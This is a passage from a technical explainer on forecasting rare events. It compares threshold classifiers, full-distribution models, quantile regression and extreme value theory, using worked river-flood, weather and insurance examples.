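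Baggio and Muzy compare the threshold model and the distribution model by their Fisher information, which measures how precisely data can estimate an unknown quantity. In the threshold model, a day with exceedance probability q adds information in proportion to q(1 − q). If q is close to zero, the label will almost certainly be "no", so it adds little information. When the event is rare, the average of q(1 − q) over all days is slightly less than the event's average probability p, so N days provide information roughly proportional to Np, the expected number of events. In the distribution model, each day adds information in proportion to 1/σ², regardless of the threshold.

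They then calculate each model's error, meaning the average squared difference between its exceedance probability and the true one. For rare events the ratio is

error of distribution model / error of threshold model ≈ K · p ln(1/p),

where K depends on the model and on σ²/s² but not on p. This has the same form as the result for the unpredictable river. The value of p ln(1/p) is 0.23 for a 10% event, 0.046 for a 1% event and 0.0069 for a 0.1% event. Moving the threshold from a 10% event to a 0.1% event therefore makes the ratio about 33 times smaller.

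Both errors shrink as the event gets rarer because the probabilities are smaller, but the Brier skill score depends on the error relative to p. When the noise and the signal have equal variance, the threshold model's error divided by p grows in proportion to p^(−2/3), apart from logarithmic factors, while the distribution model's shrinks in proportion to p^(1/3). If the training record stays the same length, the threshold model's skill must eventually collapse as p falls.

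The derivation assumes nearly unbiased models, a known σ, Gaussian noise and a sample with many events, so the formula doesn't cover a river with three floods on record.

Baggio and Muzy tested the formula on artificial data with 12 inputs. They gave both models the same small neural network, with two hidden layers of 32 units, and trained each on 30 separate sets of 65,536 cases. They varied the event probability from 0.3 down to 0.001, where a training set contains only about 66 events. The errors changed with this probability much as the theory predicts. They fitted a scale factor to each curve, so the test can't show whether the theory gets the absolute size of the errors right.

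The distribution model had a higher Peirce score (hit rate minus false-alarm rate) than the threshold model at every event probability, and the gap was larger for rarer events. The distribution model's score kept rising as events became rarer, because very high outcomes in the simulated data occur mainly when the predictable part of the outcome is high. The threshold model's score also rose at first, but then fell because there were too few events to fit it well.

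### Wind and rain in southern France

Baggio and Muzy also compared the two approaches on hourly weather records from south-eastern France for 2016–2018, with 278 stations for wind and 268 for rain. Both models forecast 1 to 6 hours ahead, using recent observations from the station and its ten nearest neighbours, plus output from two simulations run by Météo-France, the national weather service. They used the same network design, with about 270,000 adjustable weights, and differed only in the final layer and the training objective. For wind, the distribution model predicted the three parameters of a skewed distribution that Baggio and Muzy had used before. For rain, it predicted the chance of a wet hour and the two parameters of a lognormal distribution for the amount. One distribution model covered every threshold, whereas the threshold approach needed a new model for each.

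The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC), where higher is better, and the logarithmic score, where lower is better. Each pair lists the threshold model first and the distribution model second.

| Event and its base rate | Hours ahead | AUC | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind, 5% | 1 | 0.958 / 0.965 | 0.095 / 0.085 |
| Wind, 5% | 6 | 0.934 / 0.943 | 0.129 / 0.111 |
| Wind, 0.5% | 1 | 0.963 / 0.982 | 0.019 / 0.010 |
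| Wind, 0.5% | 6 | 0.955 / 0.969 | 0.024 / 0.014 |
| Rain, about 4% | 1 | 0.971 / 0.975 | 0.075 / 0.069 |
| Rain, about 4% | 6 | 0.934 / 0.942 | 0.104 / 0.093 |
| Rain, about 0.4% | 1 | 0.954 / 0.972 | 0.025 / 0.018 |
| Rain, about 0.4% | 6 | 0.872 / 0.941 | 0.031 / 0.019 |

For the more common events, the difference in AUC is less than 0.01, which few users would notice. For the rarest rain in the table, 6 hours ahead, the AUC is 0.872 for the threshold model and 0.941 for the distribution model. Given one hour with the event and one without, the threshold model ranks them wrongly 13% of the time and the distribution model 6% of the time. The threshold model's logarithmic score of 0.031 is also worse than the roughly 0.026 from forecasting the base rate every hour, and its Brier skill score is negative. Recalibrating the probabilities against past results might improve these two scores somewhat,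 but it would not close the gap in AUC.

A threshold model runs short of information here even though each training set contained more than three million cases. A threshold that the wind exceeds in 0.2% of hours gives about 7,000 exceedances, but the number of independent events is much smaller, because the exceedances come from roughly 930 training days and a single storm can push the wind above the threshold at dozens of stations for several hours.

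For wind, the distribution model's Peirce score increased as the events became rarer, as in the theory. For rain, it stayed at about 0.85 for forecasts one hour ahead and 0.75 for six hours ahead, and the gap between the two models widened because the threshold model got worse. Baggio and Muzy suggest that the inputs are more useful for telling wet hours from dry ones than for telling heavy rain from very heavy rain.

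The size of the gap is uncertain for two reasons. First, Baggio and Muzy calculated the scores on the validation and test data together, although they had used the validation data to decide when to stop training. They combined the two because the test set, 5% of the dates, gave noisy results alone, and they report that the ranking was the same on both sets. Second, they used standard training settings instead of tuning each model. The networks trained on batches of 512 cases, so a batch for the 0.4% event contained two events on average. A threshold model tuned for such rare events might have done better.

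The choice of distribution made little difference for rain. Replacing the lognormal with an inverse Gaussian gave similar results, and a Weibull did slightly worse. Baggio and Muzy caution that a badly chosen family could still remove the whole advantage. An earlier version of the study, *Forecasting threshold exceedance of atmospheric variables at a specific location* (2026), suggested more broadly that extremes come mainly from shifts of the entire distribution and not from unpredictable outliers. In the public review of that version, Baggio and Muzy agreed with a referee that the formulas hold only under the model's assumptions.

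The study's results support training on measured values instead of labels. The study did not include quantile regression, which also trains on measured values but makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. It could do better or worse than the study's models at a 0.4% threshold.

### Other comparisons

The wave forecasts of Cerqueira and Torgo also suggest that reducing the outcome to a label, above or below a threshold, loses useful information. They used hourly buoy records from 2000 to 2020 and set the threshold at the 99th percentile of the training data, 3.17 m on average. They left out hours when the waves had recently been above that level, so that the models had to predict the start of an event, from 1 to 24 hours ahead. They compared three classifiers with four regression models, whose forecasts they converted into probabilities with a Weibull curve. The regression neural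 network had the highest AUC. In the most direct comparison, a random forest (an average of many decision trees) trained on wave heights did better than one trained on labels. Adding synthetic events to balance the labels helped the classifier only slightly.

The exception was LASSO, a linear regression that was too simple to learn much from the measured values. It made the worst forecasts of wave height, and its exceedance probabilities were also worse than the classifiers'.

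These results provide little evidence about the Weibull curve. Cerqueira and Torgo estimated its shape and scale once from the training data and moved only its location, so the exceedance probability depends on the forecast height alone. Ranking the hours by probability is then much the same as ranking them by forecast height, and almost any other fixed curve would have given a similar AUC. A user who wants to act when the probability reaches 2% needs to know whether the probabilities are calibrated, which the AUC doesn't measure.

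*A comparison of ensemble post-processing methods for extreme events* (Williams, Ferro and Kwasniok, 2015) tested forecasting methods on the Lorenz 1996 model, a small set of equations that imitates the atmosphere. Three methods that produce full distributions forecast rare events about equally well, and better than logistic regression, a threshold model. The three methods were quite different from one another, so their advantage probably did not come from a lucky choice of distribution.

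Messner, Mayr and colleagues (2013) found more mixed results for wind and rain in Paris and Vienna. In *Extending Extended Logistic Regression for Ensemble Post-Processing*, they fitted the same logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with slightly heavier tails than a Gaussian, in two ways. One version used only the range each outcome fell into, with the long-run deciles as boundaries, and the other used the exact values. Fitting to ranges gave slightly better probabilities for those ranges, but fitting to exact values gave better full distributions, as measured by the CRPS. The journal version, *Extending extended logistic regression* (2014), uses data from several European locations and also finds that exact values give better full distributions.

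If the logistic curve had been exactly right, fitting it to the exact values should have done better on both measures. The slightly worse result suggests that the curve was slightly wrong, and that fitting it to the ranges improved it at the boundaries. Focusing the fit on the levels that matter can therefore help there, but it can make forecasts worse elsewhere. In Vienna, the version fitted to ranges did badly on very heavy rain because its highest boundary was the 90% quantile. Adding a boundary at the 95% quantile improved it substantially.

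Messner and colleagues also fitted a separate logistic regression at each boundary, which took 27 coefficients for wind instead of 4. These models lost the most skill when the training record was short. With only 50 days of wind data, they did worse than the raw weather simulations. But none of the events was rare, so the study can't show which approach is better for a 1% event.

### When ordinary days mislead

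A distribution model uses data from ordinary days to estimate the chance of an extreme one. This works if the same process produces both. Suppose instead that the river has two kinds of day. On mild days its level is Gaussian with a mean of 3.0 m and a standard deviation of 0.7 m. On cold days the level is usually Gaussian with a mean of 2.5 m and the same standard deviation, but on one cold day in fifty an ice jam raises it to 5.5 m.

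The true chance of topping the 5.0 m levee is 0.2% on a mild day and 2.0% on a cold one. The jams raise the average for cold days only slightly, to 2.56 m, and increase the standard deviation to 0.81 m. A Gaussian fitted to each kind of day gives a 0.13% chance of passing 5.0 m on a cold day and 0.21% on a mild day. Cold days therefore appear safer under the fitted model, although topping the levee is about nine times as likely on those days.

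| | True chance of passing 5.0 m | Gaussian model | Events in 1,000 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild day | 0.2% | 0.21% | about 2 |
| Cold day | 2.0% | 0.13% | about 20 |

A threshold model can show that cold days are worse using only the last column. A longer record would make its estimates more precise, but would not correct the Gaussian model's error, which comes from the shape of the curve and not from the measured levels. A distribution with a separate component for ice jams would give the right answer, but the forecaster has to know to include that component.

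A milder version of the problem arises when the inputs predict the spread of the outcome but the model lets only the mean change. A commenter on Erik's post describes two groups with almost the same mean but standard deviations of 1 and 2. The share of outcomes below −0.5 is 31% in the first group and 40% in the second. Reliably detecting that difference takes 443 people per group, whereas detecting the 0.001 difference in means would take about 39 million. Erik replied that statisticians have separate tests for a change in variance. The equivalent in forecasting is to let the spread vary with the inputs, as the French wind and rain models did.

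Choosing between a threshold model and a distribution model is therefore partly a choice between a noisy estimate and a biased one. In the simplest case, counting n events gives an estimate with a typical relative error of about 1/√n, which is 50% for 4 events and 10% for 100. So if a distribution model understates the chance of a flood by half, counting is about as accurate after four floods. If the distribution model is only 10% off, counting needs about 100 events to be as accurate, which for a daily event with a base rate of 1% means 27 years of records. A threshold model with many inputs needs even more events, because it has to estimate how the probability changes with each input. Extreme value theory is a compromise in which the forecaster fits a curve only to the highest outcomes.

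Sometimes there are no measurements. A town chronicle may list the years when the river flooded the market square without recording the depth of the water, and an electricity company may know that a line failed in a storm but not how close the other lines came to failing. Such records are enough to fit a threshold model, but not a regression on the water level or the load.

Many records combine exact values with values known only to lie beyond some limit. If a gauge stops working at 5.0 m, the forecaster can still fit a distribution by using the exact levels below that height and treating the rest as "above 5.0 m". Messner and colleagues' model for exact values does the same at the low end, treating a day without rain as "zero or below" on the fitted curve. Statisticians call this method censored regression, and it uses all the information the instrument recorded.

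## Quantile regression at one, several and all levels

Quantile regression minimises the pinball loss, which appeared earlier as the cost of building a barrier to the wrong height. It assumes no particular distribution for the outcome, so a forecast at level 0.99 depends on rare events about as heavily as a threshold model does.

### The pinball loss

At quantile level τ, the penalty is τ for each metre the river rises above the forecast and 1 − τ for each metre it falls short. At level 0.99 these penalties are 0.99 and 0.01, so the best forecast is high enough that the river rarely exceeds it.

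The expected loss L(x) of a forecast x has the same form as the expected cost of the town's barrier, with τ as the shortage cost and 1 − τ as the excess cost. Its slope is therefore

L′(x) = F(x) − τ.

The slope is zero at the quantile. The second derivative is the density f(x), which is never negative, so this point is a minimum.

The next table gives the expected loss at level 0.99 under the Gaussian forecast of tomorrow's river level.

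| Forecast | Chance the river stays below it | Expected pinball loss |
|---|---|---|
| 4.50 m | 92.3% | 3.41 cm |
| 5.00 m | 98.4% | 1.90 cm |
| 5.13 m | 99.0% | 1.87 cm |
| 5.50 m | 99.8% | 2.04 cm |
| 6.00 m | 99.98% | 2.50 cm |

The best forecast is 5.13 m, as expected, but the expected loss changes little around it. A forecast of 5.50 m is 37 cm too high and raises the expected loss by less than 2 mm. The curvature of the expected loss at its minimum equals the probability density there, which is 0.04 per metre at the 99% quantile and 0.57 per metre at the median. A forecaster therefore needs much more data to locate a high quantile than the median.

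In practice the forecaster minimises the average loss over past days. Suppose there are 1,000 days and no predictors. Raising the forecast by 1 cm adds 0.01 cm of loss for each day below it and removes 0.99 cm for each day above it. These changes balance when 990 days are below the forecast and 10 are above, so the fitted quantile is about the tenth-highest level on record. It would be the same if the highest flood had been 2 m higher. That is helpful if the highest reading came from a faulty gauge, but it also means the fitted quantile does not indicate how far the river rises above it.

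### From one number to a model

The econometricians Roger Koenker and Gilbert Bassett introduced quantile regression in 1978. In their linear model, the conditional quantile is a straight line in the predictor:

Q(τ | x) = a(τ) + b(τ)x.

The forecaster chooses the intercept a and the slope b to minimise the average pinball loss, and both can differ between levels. Suppose the river's mean level is 2.0 m plus 3 cm for every millimetre of rain, and its standard deviation is 0.3 m plus 0.8 cm per millimetre. With 50 mm of rain, the mean is 3.5 m and the standard deviation is 0.7 m, as before. The median then rises by 3.0 cm per millimetre and the 99% quantile by 4.9 cm. Ordinary regression would estimate only the slope of the median, and someone who added a fixed safety margin to its forecasts would underestimate the danger on the wettest days.

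Newer methods replace the straight line with more flexible models. Gradient boosting adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to reduce the pinball loss left by the earlier ones. A quantile regression forest weights past days by how often its trees group them with today, then takes a weighted quantile of their outcomes. The forest cannot forecast a value higher than the highest in its training record, which is a serious limitation for forecasting extremes.

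A neural network can minimise the pinball loss with one output for each level. It can instead take the level as an extra input. The forecaster then draws a random level for each training case, so that one network learns the quantiles at all levels. Training this way amounts to minimising half the CRPS.

### How precisely data fix a high quantile

Consider n independent days without predictors. The share of days on which the river stays below a fixed height varies from sample to sample, with variance τ(1 − τ)/n. Near the quantile, an error of one percentage point in that share moves the estimated height by 0.01/f, where f is the density at the quantile. The variance of the sample quantile is therefore approximately

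τ(1 − τ)/(n f²).

Suppose an insurer's daily losses follow an exponential distribution with a mean of €1 million, and the insurer has 10,000 days of records. The 99% quantile is ln(100), or €4.61 million, and the density there is 0.01 per €1 million. The standard error of the estimated quantile is √(0.99 × 0.01/10,000)/0.01, or about €0.10 million, which is 2% of the quantile. If the insurer instead counts the days with losses above €4.61 million, it will find about 100, so its estimate of the 1% exceedance probability will have a relative standard error of about 10%.

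The error in the quantile and the error in the exceedance probability contain the same information in different units, although the quantile may look five times easier to estimate. In this tail, raising the threshold by €0.1 million lowers the probability of exceeding it by about 10%, so an insurer whose quantile estimate is off by €0.1 million is also off by about 10% on the exceedance probability.

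| Level | Expected days above it, out of 10,000 | Standard error of quantile | Standard error of exceedance probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1,000 | 1.3% | 3% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 2.2% | 10% |
| 0.999 | 10 | 4.6% | 32% |

The tail determines how the two percentages relate. If the chance of exceeding a loss is inversely proportional to the square of its size, a common pattern for heavy-tailed losses, a 10% error in the probability corresponds to a 5% error in the quantile. For the Gaussian river, the same error in the probability corresponds to an error of about 2.6 cm in the quantile.

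The formula also shows that quantile regression is no more precise than a threshold model when there are no predictors. On the river that nobody could predict, assuming a bell curve made each day of data as informative as 14 days of counting. A sample quantile doesn't use that assumption and gets none of the gain, because finding the height that 1% of days exceed is itself a form of counting. With predictors, quantile regression can be more precise than a threshold model.

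### Several levels and all levels

A single quantile can be misleading about the tail around it. On the river where one cold day in fifty brings an ice jam, the 95% quantile is 4.15 m on mild days and 3.81 m on cold ones, so cold days look safer. But the 99% quantile is 4.63 m on mild days and 5.5 m on cold ones. Quantile regression at both levels would show this reversal even if the forecaster didn't know about ice jams, whereas the Gaussian model did not show it.

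*Efficient distributional regression trees learning algorithms for calibrated non-parametric probabilistic forecasts* (2025) describes fitting several quantile levels as a bridge between one quantile and a full distribution. The simplest way is to train a separate model for each level. A single model can instead minimise the sum of the pinball losses across levels, which takes less computing and uses what the model learns about the predictors at every level.

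Adding up the losses gives the extremes less weight than the middle of the distribution. For tomorrow's river, the smallest possible expected loss is 28 cm at the median and 1.9 cm at the 99% quantile. The same percentage improvement therefore lowers the total more at the median, and a model with limited flexibility will fit the middle first. Forecasters who care mainly about the tail can leave out the middle levels or give the high ones more weight.

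Training on every level at once can also reduce accuracy. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025), which is mainly about causal reasoning, includes a small simulation of what it calls infinite quantile regression. The model turns a random number between 0 and 1, which serves as the quantile level, into an outcome. On 5,000 test cases it was less accurate than gradient boosting fitted separately at levels 0.05, 0.5 and 0.95. Its error grew with the level, which is a problem for flood forecasting, where the high levels matter most. It also produced outliers among the high outcomes. The paper recommends standard quantile regression when users need only a few levels, and a model of the whole distribution when they will use it to answer many different questions. This is only one simulation, so the results may not hold for every network that takes the level as an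 input.

### When quantiles cross

A 99% quantile can't be lower than a 95% quantile for the same day. Models fitted separately at the two levels can still produce such forecasts, because nothing in the training links them. For the river whose level depends on rain, suppose that a short record gives these two lines, with rain in millimetres and the quantile in metres:

95% quantile = 2.45 + 0.045 × rain

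99% quantile = 2.85 + 0.041 × rain

With 50 mm of rain, the forecast 95% and 99% quantiles are 4.70 and 4.90 m, so the higher quantile has the higher value, as it should. The lines cross at 100 mm. With 120 mm, the 95% quantile is 7.85 m and the 99% quantile is 7.77 m. If a bridge deck is at 7.80 m, these forecasts imply that a user with a cost-loss ratio of 5% should close the bridge, while a more cautious user with a ratio of 1% should leave it open.

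Fitted quantiles are most likely to cross when their levels are close together and at unusual values of the predictors, where data are sparse. Forecasters of extremes work with both. Koenker, Leorato and Peracchi (2013), in *Distributional vs. Quantile Regression*, point out that crossing largely disappears in very large samples if the models are correct. If the models are wrong, the quantiles may cross even with unlimited data.

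Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Galichon proposed a simple way to fix crossed quantiles, called rearrangement, in *Quantile and Probability Curves Without Crossing* (2007). For a given day, the forecaster computes the fitted quantiles at many evenly spaced levels and treats them as a sample of possible outcomes. The share of these values at or below y becomes the new estimate of F(y). Inverting that estimate gives quantiles in the right order, which in effect sorts the fitted values. On the day with 120 mm of rain, the 95% quantile becomes 7.77 m and the 99% quantile becomes 7.85 m.

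The true quantiles on that day are 7.67 and 8.53 m, so sorting has brought both forecasts closer to the truth. The two forecasts no longer contradict each other, but most of the error that caused the contradiction remains, and the 99% forecast is still 68 cm too low.

The other approach is to prevent crossing during training. Roger Koenker and Pin Ng developed a method in 2005 that fits a set of linear quantiles together and requires them to stay in order. Two straight lines with different slopes must cross somewhere, so the forecaster has to choose the range of predictor values over which the requirement applies. A neural network can keep the quantiles in order by predicting the lowest one and then a series of positive steps up to the others. These constraints can improve the high quantiles by tying them to lower ones, which have more data, but they can also spread an error from one level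 to the next.

### Choosing levels for a tail

Evenly spaced levels suit the middle of a distribution. The 19 levels from 0.05 to 0.95 describe ordinary outcomes well, but not how the highest 5% are distributed. Levels for a tail are better spaced by exceedance probability, for example at 10%, 5%, 2%, 1% and 0.5%, each about half the one before. If the tail is exponential, the resulting quantiles are roughly equally spaced.

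Forecasters can also choose levels to match users' cost-loss ratios, and fitting the car dealer's 0.98 and the museum's 0.99 directly avoids interpolation. The length of the record limits how high a level they can fit. Ten years of daily data should contain about 37 days above the 99% quantile but only about 4 above the 99.9% quantile, and levels with almost no data above them require other methods.

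Interpolating between quantile levels reintroduces an assumption about the distribution's shape. Suppose the dealer has only tomorrow's 95% and 99% quantiles, 4.65 and 5.13 m, and wants to know the chance of exceeding 5.0 m. Linear interpolation, which treats all heights between the two quantiles as equally likely, gives 2.1%. This is above the dealer's ratio of 2%, so the dealer would move the cars, even though the true chance is 1.6% and they should stay where they are.

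If the dealer instead assumes an exponential tail, the answer is 1.5%, which is closer to the truth and leads to the right decision. In most tails the density falls with height, so a straight line between two high quantiles overstates the probabilities of exceeding the values between them. With more levels, the choice of interpolation matters less.

### Quantile regression or many thresholds

Distribution regression also models the whole distribution without assuming that the outcome follows a named distribution, such as the normal. In 1995, Silverio Foresi and Franco Peracchi proposed a version that partially describes the distribution using a fixed number of cutoffs. Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Melly (2009), in *Inference on Counterfactual Distributions*, extended it to a continuum of cutoffs and used both distribution regression and quantile regression to study changes in American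 wages.

Koenker and colleagues compared the precision of quantile regression and distribution regression. Distribution regression at a single cutoff is a threshold model, so their results are also relevant to the choice between quantile regression and one threshold.

They began with a linear model in which the predictor shifts the outcome up or down and the noise always has the same distribution. In that model, the information that one day adds about the coefficients is proportional to

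w(p) = g²/(p(1 − p)),

where p is the probability that the outcome falls below the level in question and g is the density of the noise at that point. For quantile regression, p is the chosen quantile level, the same every day. For distribution regression, p is the chance of staying below a fixed cutoff, which changes with the predictor.

With logistic noise, w(p) is proportional to p(1 − p), so a threshold model again gets almost no information from days when the river is far below the cutoff. Quantile regression at the median gets the maximum information from every day, because the median moves with the forecast. At level 0.99, quantile regression gets the same small amount from every day, because p(1 − p) is always 0.0099.

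If the predictor explains nothing, p is the same every day for both methods and they are equally precise. They also give identical estimates when the only predictor is a yes-or-no variable such as winter or summer, because each method then only sorts or counts the outcomes within each season.

Koenker and colleagues prove that converting a quantile estimate into a probability estimate multiplies its variance by f², whichever method produced it. The comparison therefore gives the same result whether the user wants a quantile or a probability, and precision alone is no reason to model exceedance probabilities directly.

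Their simulations used one predictor, spread evenly between 0 and 1, with logistic noise. They set the slope so that the predictor explained 90%, 50% or 10% of the variance of the outcome, and drew 1,000 samples at each size (100, 500 and 2,500 cases). They fitted between 39 and 156 levels or cutoffs, depending on the sample size, and interpolated linearly between them.

Under the large-sample formulas, quantile regression's advantage reached about 560%, at an R² of 0.90, which means distribution regression would need 6.6 times as many observations to be as precise. Distribution regression tended to do better near levels 0 and 1, and over a wider range of levels when the predictor explained less. Its largest advantage was about 360%, at an R² of 0.50.

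The tables in the paper stop at level 0.9. In the next table, the rows for 0.9 give its large-sample values, and the rows for 0.99 apply the same formulas to the same model at the higher level. Each number is the error variance of distribution regression divided by that of quantile regression, so values above 1 favour quantile regression. (The text of the paper describes the ratio the other way round, but the table captions define it as here.)

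| R² | Level | Low predictor value (0.25) | Middle value (0.50) | High value (0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.9 | 2.40 | 4.27 | 2.68 |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 0.50 | 0.9 | 1.13 | 1.85 | 1.04 |
| 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| 0.10 | 0.9 | 1.03 | 1.14 | 0.93 |
| 0.10 | 0.99 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.9 |

At an R² of 0.90, quantile regression loses most of its advantage when the level rises from 0.9 to 0.99, and distribution regression becomes more precise at the low predictor value. If the predictor is rain, the low value is a fairly dry day, and the river exceeds that day's 99% quantile much more often on wet days. A threshold model at that height uses data from the wet days to estimate the probability on the dry one. Quantile regression at level 0.99 relies on only the 1% of days, wet or dry, when the river exceeds that day's own 99% quantile.

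To carry the result over, the threshold model needs a curve that relates the probability to rain. In these calculations it uses the logistic curve that generated the data. Koenker and colleagues stress that quantile regression can estimate the slope without knowing the shape of the noise, whereas distribution regression needs the right curve or a good estimate of it. Distribution regression's advantage at level 0.99 therefore comes partly from an assumption, as does the Gaussian model's advantage over counting.

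The formulas also describe what happens at a fixed level as the sample grows. With 2,500 cases, only 25 exceed the 99% quantile, so the approximation may be poor. In their theory, Chernozhukov and colleagues typically exclude the outcome's tails from estimation.

In another set of simulations, unequal variance reversed the ranking in the lower part of the distribution. The noise had a standard deviation 63% larger when the predictor was above 0.4, and both methods allowed for the change. At the middle predictor value, the ratio of distribution regression's error variance to quantile regression's fell to 0.355 at level 0.3. The two methods were nearly equal at level 0.9, the highest in the table, where the ratio was 1.12 at the middle predictor value and between 1.0 and 1.1 at the other two.

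With the same number of grid points, interpolation also added about twice as much squared bias to distribution regression as to quantile regression, so distribution regression needs more closely spaced cutoffs.

Besides precision, the choice between the two methods depends on how their coefficients are interpreted and on the type of outcome. A coefficient from quantile regression on the river is in centimetres of water per millimetre of rain, while one from distribution regression describes the change in the odds of staying below a given height. *Minimum Distance Estimation of Quantile Panel Data Models* (2025) uses quantile regression to study the effect of the US Food Stamp Program on birth weight and describes its coefficients as more intuitive, although the method requires a continuous outcome. According to *Shape Regressions* (Leorato and Peracchi, 2015), distribution regression is the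 more natural choice for counts, censored records and several outcomes at once.

### When the model is wrong

Leorato and Peracchi also compared the two methods when the linear models behind them are slightly wrong. They let this flaw shrink at the same rate as the sampling error, so that both still mattered in large samples. Averaged over the predictor, quantile regression's variance was always smaller, but its bias was sometimes larger.

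When the spread of the outcome grew with the square of the predictor, quantile regression and distribution regression were both biased, but quantile regression had the smaller bias and the smaller total error. When the noise was a mixture of a logistic and a heavier-tailed distribution, distribution regression was slightly biased. Quantile regression was unbiased because it doesn't assume a shape for the noise.

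Distribution regression did better than quantile regression when the true relationship was curved and the models left out the curve, because its smaller bias outweighed its larger variance. It was also unbiased when the linear model applied to a transformed outcome, such as its logarithm, since passing 5.0 m is the same event whether the forecaster works in metres or log metres. The simulations in *Comparing Distribution and Quantile Regression* (2015) were in line with these calculations.

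Rivers often respond to rain along a curve, so the case where the model omits that curve is realistic. But it is the easiest case to fix, by adding a squared term or using boosted trees, and the fix removes distribution regression's advantage. The shape of the noise is harder to check at high levels, where there are few observations, so quantile regression is the safer choice there.

*Risk Bounds For Distributional Regression* (Madrid Padilla, Madrid Padilla and Chatterjee, 2025) gives error bounds for flexible versions of distribution regression. The method fits the yes-or-no labels at each cutoff by least squares, subject to a constraint on how the probabilities vary. If the probabilities can only rise along an ordered predictor, the average squared error shrinks at least as fast as n^(−2/3), where n is the number of cases, so eight times as much data cuts the bound to a quarter. The bound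 holds at the worst cutoff as well as on average over cutoffs. For neural networks, the bound for the whole distribution shrinks at the same rate as an earlier bound for predicting the mean.

These bounds are of little use for rare events. With 10,000 cases, n^(−2/3) is 0.0022, which corresponds to a typical error of 4.6 percentage points if the unknown constant in the bound is 1. An error of that size is acceptable when the probability is near 50%, but it makes an estimate of a probability near 1% useless. Actual errors in the tail should be much smaller, but the theory does not show how much smaller.

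In experiments with samples of 400 to 1,600 cases, Madrid Padilla and colleagues found that their estimators did better than smoothing splines, random forests and several other methods. On crime counts from 3,844 areas of Chicago, the estimators' average CRPS was 0.098, against 0.122 for smoothing splines. They did not test quantile regression, so the results don't show whether it or their own method is better with flexible models.

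## Quantiles beyond the range of the data

Ten years of data contain only about four days above the 99.9% quantile, so quantile regression without predictors returns the fourth-highest river level on record. For the 99.99% quantile and every quantile above it, the method returns the highest river level on record, so the estimate stays the same even if a longer-lasting flood wall requires a higher quantile.

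### Where the observations run out

How well ordinary quantile regression estimates the quantile at level τ from n observations depends on n(1 − τ), the expected number of observations above that quantile. In *Neural Networks for Extreme Quantile Regression*, Pasche and Engelke (2022) call a level intermediate if this number grows without limit as the record gets longer and the level rises, and extreme if it stays finite or falls to zero. Ordinary quantile regression works at intermediate levels and fails at extreme ones. In their illustration with samples of 1,000 outcomes and no predictors, the estimates differed clearly from the true quantiles at levels above 0.999, where the expected number of higher values in a sample is less than one.

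As a rule of thumb, *Extremal Quantile Regression* (Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Kaji, 2016) suggests having at least 30 observations beyond a quantile before trusting the usual bell-curve approximation for the error in its estimate. Ten years of daily data just meet this standard at the 0.99 quantile, but the 0.999 quantile would take 82 years.

Estimating extreme quantiles takes more data when they depend on predictors. Suppose 100 days out of 10,000 lie above their 99% quantile, and one predictor marks a condition that occurs on 2% of days. Only about two of the 100 days provide information about the tail under that condition. *Inference for Extremal Conditional Quantile Models* (2009) recommends switching to extreme value methods when this smaller count is below about 15 to 20. In its simulations with heavy tails, ordinary 90% confidence intervals for extreme quantiles contained the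 true value much less than 90% of the time, while intervals based on extreme value theory came close to 90%.

### The generalised Pareto tail

Extreme value theory makes up for the missing observations with an assumption about the tail. It asks for less than a Gaussian or Weibull model does, because it concerns only outcomes above some high level u. Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026), in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, compare it to the central limit theorem. Just as averages of many different quantities approach a bell curve, the excess over u approaches a generalised Pareto distribution as u rises, for the large majority of well-known distributions. The chance that an outcome above u exceeds it by more than z is then

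P(Y > u + z | Y > u) ≈ (1 + ξz/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The scale σ has the units of the outcome and sets how far the outcome typically exceeds u. The shape ξ determines how quickly the probability falls at higher values. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−z/σ), an exponential tail with an average excess of σ. A Gaussian tail approaches this case, though slowly. A positive ξ gives a heavy tail. For example, ξ is 0.5 when the probability of exceeding a given loss falls with the square of its size. A negative ξ gives a tail that ends at u − σ/ξ.

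The shape ξ determines how the average excess changes as the threshold u rises. If the excess over u is generalised Pareto with scale σ, the excess over u + d is too, with the same shape and a scale of σ + ξd. Padoan and Rizzelli (2025), in *Statistical Prediction of Peaks Over a Threshold*, use this property, called threshold stability, to carry predictions far into the tail. Suppose a river's excesses over 4.0 m have a scale of 0.4 m. If the shape is zero, the river exceeds 4.0 m by an average of 40 cm when it passes that level, and the average is the same for 5.0 m. With a shape of 0.2, the averages are 50 cm over 4.0 m and 75 cm over 5.0 m. With a shape of −0.2, they are 33 and 17 cm, and the river can never pass 6.0 m.

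### Extrapolating from a lower quantile

To forecast an extreme quantile, the forecaster first estimates a conditional quantile at an intermediate level τ₀, using any ordinary method, and then fits a generalised Pareto distribution to the excesses on days when the outcome was above that day's own quantile. The chance of passing a higher level y is 1 − τ₀ times the generalised Pareto probability. Setting this equal to 1 − τ and solving for y gives

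Q(τ) = Q(τ₀) + (σ/ξ)[((1 − τ)/(1 − τ₀))^(−ξ) − 1],

or Q(τ₀) + σ ln((1 − τ₀)/(1 − τ)) when the shape is zero.

Suppose the 95% quantile for tomorrow is 4.0 m and the scale is 0.4 m. The 99.9% quantile is exceeded 50 times less often, so for a shape of 0.1 the formula gives 4.0 + 4 × (50^0.1 − 1), or 5.9 m. The next table gives the results for other shapes and levels.

| Shape ξ | 99% quantile | 99.9% quantile | 99.99% quantile |
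|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 4.6 m | 5.1 m | 5.4 m |
| 0 | 4.6 m | 5.6 m | 6.5 m |
| 0.1 | 4.7 m | 5.9 m | 7.4 m |
| 0.2 | 4.8 m | 6.4 m | 8.9 m |

Changing the shape from 0 to 0.2 hardly affects the 99% quantile, but it moves the 99.9% quantile by 80 cm and the 99.99% quantile by 2.4 m. The shape ξ is also hard to estimate. With k independent excesses, the standard error of the usual estimate is about (1 + ξ)/√k. Ten years of daily data have about 182 days above the 95% quantile, so if the true shape is 0.1, the standard error is about 0.08, which is too large to rule out either 0 or 0.2.

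The same fit gives exceedance probabilities. The telephone exchange, at 6.0 m, needs action when its chance of flooding is above 0.1%. That chance is 0.03%, 0.09% or 0.16% for shape parameters of 0, 0.1 and 0.2 respectively. Of these, only a shape of 0.2 calls for action, and the data do not show which shape is right.

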